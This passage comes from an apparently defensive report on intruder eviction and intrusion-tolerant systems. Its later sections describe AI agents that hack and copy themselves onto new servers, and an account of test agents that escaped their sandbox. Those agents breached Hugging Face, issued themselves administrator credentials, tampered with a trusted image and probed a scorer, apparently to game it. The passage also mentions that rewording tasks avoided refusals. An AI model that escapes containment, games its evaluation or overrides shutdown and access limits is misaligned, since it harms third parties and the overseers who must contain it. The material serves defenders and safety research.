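The official position had changed little by September, when Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, wrote that federal officials had repeatedly warned that Salt Typhoon remains a threat. The bill would have carriers, suppliers and government agencies write shared security practices within 18 months of passage, and would create a system for independent assessors to certify companies that follow them. Participation would be voluntary for carriers.

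## Systems designed to recover again and again under attack

Most of the responders described so far tried to remove an intruder for good. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead assumed that an adversary will keep getting into some machines, however often defenders clean them. They ask how a group of machines can keep a secret, or keep giving correct answers, while the adversary controls a few of them at any one time.

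### An adversary that moves between machines

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, described a mobile adversary that moves through a network like a worm. It can corrupt every machine eventually, but only a limited number at a time. Earlier work on secure distributed computing had limited how many machines the adversary could corrupt over the system's whole life.

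In this model, the adversary is a player with t pebbles, who places them on any t machines at the start of each round. While a pebble is on a machine, the player controls it completely and can read its memory, send false messages from it or shut it down. Lifting a pebble represents the defenders detecting the infection. The machine then restarts from a program in read-only memory. The player chooses which infections the defenders detect, and can leave a pebble on one machine forever.

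Suppose the valve maker has ten servers and the intruders can control at most three at a time. If they move to new servers each month, they will have been in all ten by the fourth month. The intruders are always in some server, but at least seven are clean at any moment, and the defences rely on the clean ones.

The limit on pebbles amounts to an assumption that defenders clean machines at least as fast as the adversary infects them. Ostrovsky and Yung call the alternative "a hopeless case". The infection model for worms depends on a similar comparison between the cleaning rate and the spread rate. Ostrovsky and Yung also assume that defenders can detect infections, because network viruses usually become noticeable after a while. That was reasonable for the viruses of 1991, but not for BRICKSTORM, which typically went unnoticed for more than a year.

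### Refreshing a shared secret

Restarting a machine doesn't take back what the adversary copied from it. The valve maker can change a stolen password, but some secrets have to stay the same for years, such as the master key an organisation uses to sign certificates.

Secret sharing protects such a key by splitting it into shares on different servers. Anyone who holds a set number of shares can reconstruct the key, but fewer shares reveal nothing about it. A patient intruder can still collect enough shares by breaking into the servers one at a time. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) adapted Ostrovsky and Yung's method into an efficient way to change the shares regularly without changing the key.

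Suppose three servers hold shares of the secret 7, and any two shares are enough to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random line that has the value 7 at zero, such as 7 + 3x. Each server's share is the line's value at that server's number, so the shares are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can trace it back to zero and find 7. One share isn't enough, because a line through a single point could have any value at zero.

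To refresh the shares:

1. Each server picks a random line that has the value zero at zero. Suppose the three lines are x, 2x and 4x.
2. Each server works out its line's value at every server's number and sends each server the matching value, encrypted.
3. Each server adds the three values to its old share.
4. Each server erases its old share and the values it used.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
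|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Value from server 1's line | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value from server 2's line | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Value from server 3's line | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| New share | 17 | 27 | 37 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 10x. The secret is still 7 because every line the servers added equals 0 at x = 0.

Suppose an intruder copied the 10 from server 1 before the refresh, lost access, and copied the 27 from server 2 after the refresh. The line through those two points starts at −7, which is not the secret. But if server 2 had kept its old share of 13, the intruder could have combined it with the 10 and found the secret, so the servers must erase their old shares.

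Real schemes use far larger numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the secret. They can also require more than two shares by using curves instead of lines. Herzberg and colleagues add checks that expose a server sending inconsistent values, and a way to rebuild a damaged share without revealing it to the other servers. Their scheme works as long as the adversary corrupts fewer than half the servers in each period.

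If a secret has to last five years, refreshing the shares every week gives an intruder one week, instead of five years, to break into enough servers to learn it. Suppose five servers each hold a share, any three shares reveal the secret, and the intruder has a 2% chance of breaking into each server in any week. Without refreshing, the intruder is practically certain to collect three shares within five years. With weekly refreshes, the chance over the same five years is about 2%.

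The 2% figure assumes that break-ins are independent and that the intruder loses each server by the end of the week. Refreshing the shares doesn't remove an intruder from a server, and one who is there during a refresh learns both the old share and the new one. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count that server as corrupted in both periods. The servers also have to renew the private keys they use to communicate, because otherwise an intruder who has lost access to a server could still impersonate it.

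The servers can use some secrets without putting them back together. For example, each can contribute part of a digital signature, so the complete signing key never exists on any one machine. This approach would be much less useful for the valve maker's drawings, because an engineer needs the whole drawing on a laptop, where an intruder could copy it.

### Replicas that restart on a schedule

A company also needs its services to give correct answers while an intruder controls some of the machines. Castro and Liskov built a system for this, described in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000). It runs several copies of a service, called replicas, on separate machines, and all the replicas carry out the same requests in the same order. In a "Byzantine" fault, a machine may do anything, including send false answers.

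If at most f replicas are faulty, a client can trust any answer that f + 1 replicas agree on, because at least one of them is non-faulty. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) explains why the service needs at least 3f + 1 replicas in total. With n replicas, f might never respond, so the service can wait for only n − f of them. If one client saves a file and another later reads it, each request reaches n − f replicas, and the two groups may have only n − 2f members in common. Up to f of those may be faulty, which leaves n − 3f non-faulty replicas that have received the new file. This number must be at least one.

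Four replicas can tolerate one that is faulty. Saving the file reaches three replicas and reading it reaches three, so at least two handle both requests, and only one of those can return false data. With three replicas, only one might handle both requests, and it could be the faulty one.

Without recovery, f is a limit for the system's whole life, and an intruder who compromises a second replica after five years can break the guarantee. Castro and Liskov restart every replica regularly, so the intruder has to compromise more than f within one short period, which they call the window of vulnerability. Each recovery has four steps:

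1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small program in read-only memory.
2. That program saves the replica's data and restarts the machine from a write-protected copy of its software.
3. The replica and its partners replace the keys that authenticate their messages.
4. The replica compares its data with the other replicas' data and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

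The timer goes off whether or not anyone suspects a problem, because a compromised replica may behave correctly until the intruder controls enough of the others. Unlike Ostrovsky and Yung's design, this one doesn't rely on detecting intrusions. The replicas restart at different times, and each may continue to process requests while it recovers. Most restarted replicas will be healthy, and taking one of these out of service while another replica is compromised could leave too few healthy ones.

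Castro and Liskov achieved a window of vulnerability of 2 to 10 minutes with little delay to users. In their 2002 tests, a file system built this way ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems with no replicas. An attacker can lengthen the window by flooding the network, but the replicas time each recovery and can alert an administrator if one takes too long.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

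- **A clean source.** The intruder must not be able to change the start-up software or the timer without physical access to the machine. If the software already contained a backdoor when the company installed it, every restart would bring the backdoor back, which is the regress of trust that Thompson described.
- **New keys.** Each replica keeps its private key in a separate chip that can sign messages without revealing the key. An intruder who could copy the key would be able to impersonate the replica after its restart.
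- **Different weaknesses.** A restart removes the intruder but leaves the flaw that let the intruder in. If all four replicas have the same flaw, one exploit may compromise them all within a single window.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet. Castro and Liskov accept that replicas help little if they tend to fail together, and they suggest giving each one a different administrator, location and software. Writing and maintaining several versions of the same service is expensive, and their 2002 system didn't support running different versions, although they had developed an extension that did.

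Replicas also do little to stop spying. Correct replicas can outvote a compromised one, but they can't stop it from leaking data. Keeping the valve maker's drawings on four replicas would protect them better against sabotage, but it would also give a spy four places to steal them from. Castro and Liskov suggest that users encrypt any data the service doesn't need to read.

### FlipIt, a game of hidden takeovers

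Restarting machines costs money and interrupts work, so a company has to decide how often to do it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this decision as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost, and neither can see who has control without moving. Each player tries to maximise their share of time in control, minus the cost of their moves.

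Suppose the valve maker resets a server every day, and the intruders break in every ten days at a moment unrelated to the resets. A break-in comes, on average, halfway between two resets, so the intruders keep the server for an average of half a day. They control it for half a day out of every ten, or 5% of the time.

| Defender resets every | Attacker breaks in every | Attacker's share of the time |
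|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 days | 5% |
| 10 days | 10 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 10 days | 83% |

These figures assume that the intruders don't know when the resets happen. If they notice each daily reset and break in again within an hour, they control the server for at least 23 hours in every 24, or about 96% of the time. The company then spends just as much on resets but gains almost nothing from them.

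The company can make its resets unpredictable. Van Dijk and colleagues show that if the chance of a reset is the same at every moment, knowing when the last one happened doesn't help predict the next. Intruders who broke in once a day would then hold the server for 63% of the time, compared with 96% if they could break in an hour after each scheduled reset. But random timing doubles the share of time held by the intruders who attack every ten days, from 5% to 10%, because they now keep the server for a full day on average before the next reset, instead of half a day.

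Random timing also doesn't help against intruders who notice a reset when it happens, for instance because their backdoor stops reporting. If they return within an hour, they still control the server about 96% of the time. The company would have to slow their return by fixing the flaw they use or changing the password they stole.

Frequent resets can also make an attack not worth the effort. Suppose each break-in takes as much effort as three days of control is worth to the intruders. If they know the reset schedule, each break-in gives them control for at most one full interval between resets, so they should give up if the company resets more often than every three days. If they don't know the schedule, they get only half an interval on average, so resetting more often than every six days is enough.

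The relative cost of a move therefore matters a great deal. A defender whose resets cost a tenth as much as a break-in will hold control 95% of the time if both players move at regular intervals, neither knows the other's timing, and each chooses the best rate against the other's. This is why van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which a company can rebuild from a clean copy much more cheaply than physical ones. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to virtual machines, password resets and the regular replacement of encryption keys.

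FlipIt assumes that every reset works, but many of the intruders in earlier cases survived one. The basic game also has only one resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it to several, because an attacker can usually choose among many targets.

The biggest problem for the valve maker is how the game measures success. Five per cent of a year is about 18 days, which is ample time to copy a fixed set of drawings, even though it is a small share for an intruder who wants to read each day's email.

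### Letting software decide when to restart

A system can restart a machine when there are signs of an intrusion, rather than on a schedule. *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) describes one such design, called TOLERANCE. A controller on each machine uses security alerts to estimate the probability that an intruder has compromised the service there, and restarts the service when that probability passes a threshold. A second controller monitors the whole group and adds machines when too few are healthy.

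Suppose the controller begins with a 2% probability that a machine is compromised, and a burst of alerts is ten times as likely on a compromised machine as on a healthy one. One burst raises the probability to about 17%, and a second raises it to 67%. With a threshold of 50%, the controller would wait after the first burst and restart the service after the second. Hammar and Stadler prove that, under certain assumptions about attacks and alerts, no other kind of rule does better than a well-chosen threshold. They also limit the time between restarts as a precaution.

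Hammar and Stadler tested TOLERANCE on a cluster of 13 physical servers. The replicas came in ten versions with different weaknesses, such as an easily guessed password or a published software flaw, and the attacker had a prepared intrusion for each. Simulated users generated ordinary traffic, so some alerts were false. The controllers made a decision every 60 seconds, and each test was repeated with 20 random seeds. The table shows the results for systems that started with three machines and had at most 15 minutes between scheduled restarts.

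| | Time with few enough faulty machines | Average delay before recovery started | Share of time in recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOLERANCE | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 9% |
| Restarts every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes | 6.5% |
| No recovery | 8% | about 1,000 minutes | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from restarting services at all. TOLERANCE did only two percentage points better than a simple timer, and it restarted services more often. Its clearer advantage was that compromised machines stayed in service for much less time. When scheduled restarts were less frequent, at 25 minutes apart, the timer's result fell to 93%, while TOLERANCE stayed at 99%.

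The intrusions in this test were fairly noisy. Every one began with a network scan, and several continued with repeated password guesses, both of which intrusion-detection software detects well. The valve maker's intruders would log in once with a valid password and might cause no alerts. TOLERANCE would then have to rely on its timer. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the controllers could also flood them with false alerts and cause needless restarts. They left attackers who adapt to the system for later work.

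These systems also depend on keeping intruders away from the controllers, which a layer of virtualisation separates from the service. The hypervisor backdoors that Mandiant found suggest that this separation may fail against the most capable intruders.

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) compares TOLERANCE with other intrusion-tolerant systems and finds that the others all restart on a schedule or by simple rules. Seven of them could use feedback from alerts, but their designers don't specify how.

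### What ordinary organisations use

Ordinary organisations are more likely to use parts of these designs than a complete one. Van Dijk and colleagues describe regular key replacement as a common precaution, and virtual machines were already widely used in data centres when they wrote. Like the automatic password changes in Active Directory and password vaults, regular key replacement limits how long a stolen secret is useful, even if nobody notices the theft.

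The evidence for complete systems comes mainly from prototypes, such as Castro and Liskov's file system and Hammar and Stadler's cluster. Castro and Liskov's design needs at least four replicas to tolerate one compromised machine, preferably each running different software. The replicas must also give identical results for identical requests, which much business software was not written to do. The expense is easier to justify for a small, critical service, such as one that signs certificates, than for a valve maker's whole network.

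A more realistic step for the company would be to give its engineers virtual desktops and rebuild them from a clean image every night. An intruder who got into one through a malicious price list would lose that foothold by morning, even if nobody noticed the attack. The nightly rebuild wouldn't affect the router, the supplier's mailbox or any password the intruder had already copied. It would also make the server that stores the clean image a much more valuable target. BRICKSTORM's operators have broken into servers that manage virtual machines, and an intruder who altered the image there would get a new foothold on every desktop each night.

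## What self-copying AI agents can do as intruders

A self-copying AI agent can install and run a working copy of itself on another machine and continue acting from there. Intrusion-tolerant systems work only while the adversary controls a limited number of machines at a time. A self-copying agent would make it harder to stay within that limit, because each machine it breaks into could run another attacker.

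A self-copying agent has to transfer its weights (the numbers that make up the trained language model), its instructions, and its harness, the program that lets the model run commands and see the results. It also needs a graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory to run the model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) add that an intruder must first break into the new machine. They also distinguish an agent's ability to copy itself from its tendency to try.

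In researchers' experiments, AI agents have copied themselves in prepared tests and have also copied themselves onto machines they had just broken into. The researchers did not test whether the copies could survive unaided on the open internet.

### Copying in a prepared test

The early results, now dated, come from Fudan University in Shanghai. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that two models copied themselves in more than half of the trials. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems, and 11 copied themselves. Some of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer.

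Air and colleagues point out that the agents in Pan's test already had access to the machine they were copying to, so the task was closer to a long software installation than to an intrusion. A company could have stopped it by withholding permission, which doesn't work against an intruder.

RepliBench, a 2025 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, split self-copying into obtaining computing resources, extracting a model's weights, installing the model elsewhere and keeping it running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, according to Air and colleagues.

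A model that succeeds on 7% of its tries has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If an agent had to complete four such steps in a row, with one try at each, it would succeed about once in 40,000 attempts. Real success rates may have been well above 7%, but the Institute scored the tasks separately, so RepliBench could not show whether a model could complete the whole sequence.

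### Copying onto a machine the agent has broken into

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in more than 1,000 runs. They used one prompt to instruct an agent to break into a named server, find login details there and install a working AI model. Each server ran a web application with a single common weakness. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

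| Model | Success rate when the model didn't refuse | Success rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% (29 of 40) |

The Qwen models, which are open-weight and so can be downloaded by anyone, copied themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead. The 81% is therefore the success rate for breaking in and installing an AI model, not for self-copying.

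Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates. This is reasonable when an attacker deploys the agent on purpose, because rewording the task avoided many of the refusals and training can remove them from an open-weight model.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in turn, breaking into each through a different weakness. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers then stopped it.

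A population of copies grows only if each one makes more than one successor, on average, before defenders remove it. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts to make one successor, and at 33% it needs three. Successful attempts took 30 to 60 minutes. If failed attempts take as long, a copy needs roughly 8 to 17 hours at the lower rate and one and a half to three hours at the higher. Defenders who remove copies faster than that will eventually eliminate them, even if they never prevent a break-in. The infection model for worms compares spread rate and cleaning rate in the same way. This comparison assumes the agent never runs out of easy targets.

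The targets in this study were very easy. They had no firewall for web traffic, no intrusion detection and no monitoring software, and each kept its login details where an intruder inside the application would find them. The prompt also named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and have suitable GPUs.

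But success rates have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Results from early 2026 probably understate what newer models can do.

### Worms that plan their own attacks

Earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so patching a machine could protect it from them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that examines each machine and works out how to attack it, using an open-weight model that runs on a single GPU.

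The worm installs the model only on infected machines that have a suitable GPU. On ordinary workstations and small connected devices, it installs only the agent software, which sends its queries to a GPU machine the worm has already infected.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows or small-device software. They had given each machine weaknesses that are common in company networks. On average, the worm gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long. The worm also read security advisories as it ran, and used them to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. An organisation that takes a month to install patches would therefore leave each new flaw open to such a worm for most of that month.

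In the infection model, a worm that grows from one machine to 20.4 out of 33 in a week, with nobody cleaning, has a spread rate of about 0.56 a day. Defenders would have to clean each infected machine within about 1.8 days on average to make the worm die out. Most of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for much longer. The estimate is rough, because the early spread may have been faster than this average and a real network would have fewer planted weaknesses.

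The adaptive worm is slower than the Morris worm, which could reinfect a cleaned machine in under half an hour. The adaptive worm needs time to reason about each target, but a single patch won't stop it.

Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to hide and no instructions to cover its tracks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of stealth. The paper also correctly notes that dividing up the network, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching still block the worm's routes. However, a defender who used to close one route now has to close many.

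### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented intrusion by AI agents into a real company took place in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

Hugging Face concluded that autonomous agents had run the whole operation, but at first it didn't know whose they were or which model they used. The agents carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived environments, and their command and control kept moving between public services. Blocking addresses would have achieved little, as with Volt Typhoon's temporary chains of routers. OpenAI later reported that, for part of the attack, the compromised servers fetched their instructions every five seconds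 from a public dataset on Hugging Face's site.

Hugging Face responded in a conventional way. It fixed the flaws that had let the intruder in, removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events using leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the systems couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the logs, which contained stolen credentials, stayed inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they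 need it.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, and had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse such work. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied software packages and used it to get out.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

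Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly.

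This motive would have been very hard for Hugging Face to guess, because it saw someone collecting credentials and private data, which looks much like espionage or preparation for extortion. A team that misreads the intruder's objective may protect the wrong machines.

The incident did not demonstrate self-copying. OpenAI's evaluation runs had started all the agents, which kept running on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's account describes agents placing a small control program on Hugging Face's servers, but does not mention them installing their own model there. In that respect the intrusion resembled the one at the valve maker, where the operators worked from outside through backdoors in the company's network.

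### How the agents returned at OpenAI

OpenAI also had to clean up its own systems, and the agents came back twice. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned staff that agents were scanning the research network, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the package service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it and created a permanent account. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

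The next day agents were communicating through the service again, and by 9 July they had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. In the terms used for human intruders, this was mostly a new attack. But OpenAI had also let the same kind of agent back onto the network, with the same impossible tasks, two days after removing it.

In the second return, on 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and working code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used these to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI notes that they didn't need to keep a backdoor, because they could make new credentials whenever they wanted. A human group can also leave stolen keys behind, but another group would have to find them and work out what they were for. Any later agent with access to the service could read the key and code within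 minutes, so responders to such an intrusion should delete the intruder's notes and files as well as its backdoors.

Agents had also tampered with part of OpenAI's trusted baseline by replacing the stored copy of a trusted software image with one of their own. A machine requesting the original might have received the replacement, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine ran it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

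On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also stopped the tests and began to fully rebuild the compromised systems. By 23 July it had locked away the weights of the models most involved. On 29 July it found one more version still running, so even the company that owned the models and the computers needed more than a week to find every running version.

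SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the intruder's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques, and recommends familiar remedies such as short-lived credentials and isolating whatever runs untrusted code. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot". The two views are compatible because ordinary security measures could have limited the damage, yet the attack happened without anyone ordering it. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

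### Comparison with a human intruder

A company planning an eviction would need to know how a self-copying agent differs from the spies and criminals it has prepared for.

| | Human group | Self-copying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | As many as the group employs | One or more wherever the model runs |
| Speed | Hours or days for many steps | 30 to 60 minutes for each copy in Palisade's tests |
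| Computing power | An ordinary computer | A suitable GPU, or a connection to one |
| Files to move | A small backdoor | About 119 gigabytes for the largest model Palisade copied |
| Lying dormant | More than a year in many BRICKSTORM cases | Possible in principle, but the experiments did not test it |
| What a defender can seize | Servers, accounts and sometimes people | Servers and accounts, but not weights that are already public |

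The most important difference from a human intruder is that an agent can operate from inside the network. Disconnecting the network from the internet, the first step of a coordinated eviction, shuts out a human intruder, but an agent running on a GPU inside the company would keep working. It could watch staff change the passwords, steal the new ones and install more backdoors. The valve maker would therefore also have to cut its machines off from each other, and shut down any that could run a model, before changing any passwords.

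The number of agents in an attack can overstate how many act independently. METR found that a few of the 700 agents at Hugging Face coordinated much of the work. Many runs, including those of all the coordinators it identified, ended early on 12 July, and the attack then slowed sharply. METR thinks the lack of useful results also contributed to the slowdown. Copies of one model probably also behave alike in many ways, so finding one copy may help defenders find the rest. But Air and colleagues saw copies choose different ways to transfer files and places to install them, so searching for one exact pattern is unreliable.

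The need for GPUs helps defenders. Suppose that only three of the valve maker's computers, which engineers use for flow simulations, have GPUs powerful enough to run the model. A worm like Guan's could infect hundreds of the others, but they would all have to send their queries to one of those three or to a machine outside. If the team disconnected the internet and switched off the three, the remaining infections would have no model to direct them. Guan and colleagues are right that the worm has no single point of control, but in a company like this it might have only three points of control. A cloud provider with thousands of GPUs would find it much harder to cut the worm off from a model. Smaller models are also improving, and the smaller Qwen models in Palisade's study can run on high-end consumer hardware.

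File size also helps defenders, at least for now. Moving 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A transfer of that size between two workstations would stand out at the valve maker, but not at a company that develops AI, where staff move such files all the time. Some agents in Palisade's tests downloaded the model from Hugging Face's public site instead of copying it from the first machine, and such a download looks even more ordinary.

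Dormancy is the least certain of these comparisons. An agent could leave its model weights on a disk and have a scheduled task start the model months later, much as BRICKSTORM's operators delayed the start of one of their backdoors. But the weights are so large that they are easier to find than a small backdoor, and a GPU that suddenly becomes busy may attract attention. A worm of Guan's type could leave only its small agent software on most machines and wait for a model to become available again. The team would then have to find those machines as well, even though none could do much alone.

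Whether defenders can seize a model's weights depends on who holds them. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model because it had never released it. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, since thousands of people already have legitimate copies. Defenders would instead have to seize the machines the intruding agent runs on, many of which would belong to other victims. A human group can also replace its servers, but unlike a self-copying agent, it can't replace an arrested operator by copying a file.

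### Whether copies could survive unaided

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire their own resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Air and colleagues distinguish this from criminals or a government deliberately using an AI worm. Both threats require an agent that can spread, but a rogue agent must also keep itself supplied with computers and have some reason to keep copying itself.

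Later evidence has strengthened parts of METR's case. Guan's worm ran on computing power taken from its victims, though only in a laboratory. Palisade's copies needed nothing from their creators once the transfer was complete. The agents at Hugging Face got through a real company's defences, which partly answers the objection that Palisade's targets were too easy. But OpenAI was paying for the computers those agents used, and a copy on the internet would have to find new computers whenever an owner noticed it.

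Powerful GPUs are expensive, so a company that owns or rents one usually wants to use it, and will investigate if something else is taking up its capacity. Air and colleagues write that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, though they expect that share to grow. A rogue copy would probably survive longest on devices that nobody checks, such as the old routers that Volt Typhoon used, but those are far too weak to run the model.

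There is also less evidence that agents will try to spread unprompted than that they can spread. According to Air and colleagues, success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a preprint from September 2025, Zhang and colleagues argued that the danger is an agent making copies nobody needs or authorised. Copying alone is not the concern, since cloud software routinely starts extra copies of itself when demand rises and shuts them down afterwards. More than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they had control of a group of servers and were under pressure to keep a service working.

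The Hugging Face intrusion is indirect evidence on this question. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, and METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined in because they thought it would help the group. An agent could similarly copy itself as a step towards finishing an ordinary job, without any lasting wish to survive. However, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into systems during the test fell more than a hundredfold when the company used the instructions and software of its public products. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such protections, so deliberate use is the more immediate threat.

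Some AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI had already moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. These decisions are harder to defend because better models should improve at overcoming the remaining obstacles, which are finding vulnerable machines, avoiding notice and running on cheaper hardware.

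By the summer of 2026, agents had broken into a defended company without copying themselves. In other cases, they had copied themselves across undefended machines. An agent that could do both would still have to stay ahead of the people trying to remove it. Researchers can't responsibly release such an agent on the internet to test how long it would last, so the first good evidence will probably come from a real incident.

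## Is recovery meaningful while the adversary holds footholds elsewhere?

The valve maker has evicted its intruders, replaced every password and rebuilt the test-bench computer. The spies still control the supplier's mailbox. A sceptical manager could argue that the company has only bought time:

1. A company has recovered when the adversary can no longer control its systems.
2. An adversary with footholds elsewhere can attack again.
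3. An adaptive adversary learns from each removal, so it will eventually succeed.
4. Recovery is therefore only an interval between two intrusions.

Several cases seem to support this. Dark Halo kept finding new ways into the same think tank, and OpenAI's agents came back twice within two weeks of their first removal. But the argument conflates what an adversary controls now with what it might control later, and a possible return with a certain one.

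### Present control and future risk

"Can no longer control" could mean that the intruders can't operate any of the company's machines or accounts today. It could also mean that they have no working password, key for forging logins, or other way back in without a new attack. Or it could mean that they will never regain control by any means.

If recovery means the intruder can never get back in, the valve maker hasn't recovered, so there is no interval to discuss. It didn't meet that standard before the first break-in either, and no company with an internet connection ever has. Clean and infected networks both fail the standard, so it can't help managers tell which one they have.

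For planning, the best standard for recovery is that the intruders would need a new attack to get back in. This is close to the "exclusive control" that Bartock and colleagues want from a recovery, and it also covers stolen secrets that nobody has used yet. By this standard, the valve maker can recover while the spies are still in the supplier's mailbox, as long as the mailbox only lets them send another malicious price list. If the supplier also had a login to the valve maker's ordering system, that would be a foothold, and the company would not have recovered until it replaced the login.

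### What an outside foothold adds

An adversary with footholds elsewhere can attack again, but so can one without any, since anyone can rent a server. Outside footholds matter only for the advantage they give. A supplier's mailbox lets intruders email an engineer who trusts that supplier. Another victim's files may give them passwords or network diagrams, and a hijacked router hides their location. A self-copying AI agent can use a machine with a suitable GPU to run another copy of itself, which can also carry out attacks.

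The valve maker can remove some of these advantages without cleaning anyone else's machines. It can have suppliers type their prices into a web form, so that engineers no longer open attachments, and it can change any password a partner might have stored. But it can't reduce the number of hijacked routers and GPUs in the world.

### From possible return to certain return

An adversary that never gives up will almost certainly succeed eventually, even if it learns nothing, as long as the defenders learn nothing either. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9^n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

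| Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Success within 10 attempts | Success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Grows by a tenth after each failure (10%, 11%, 12.1% and so on) | 83% | 100% |
| Halves after each failure (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) | 19% | 19% |

In the last row, the intruders will probably never get in, even if they keep trying forever. Few companies could keep halving the risk, but the row shows that an adversary can keep adapting and still fail if the defender adapts faster.

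The evidence from these cases is mixed. The Barracuda intruders began changing their malware on the day the company issued its removal script. The Russian officers who broke into the DCCC, however, failed to reconnect to their malware, although they had been studying CrowdStrike for weeks. An intruder's knowledge also goes out of date. If the valve maker redesigns its network during the rebuild, the spies' old map becomes misleading.

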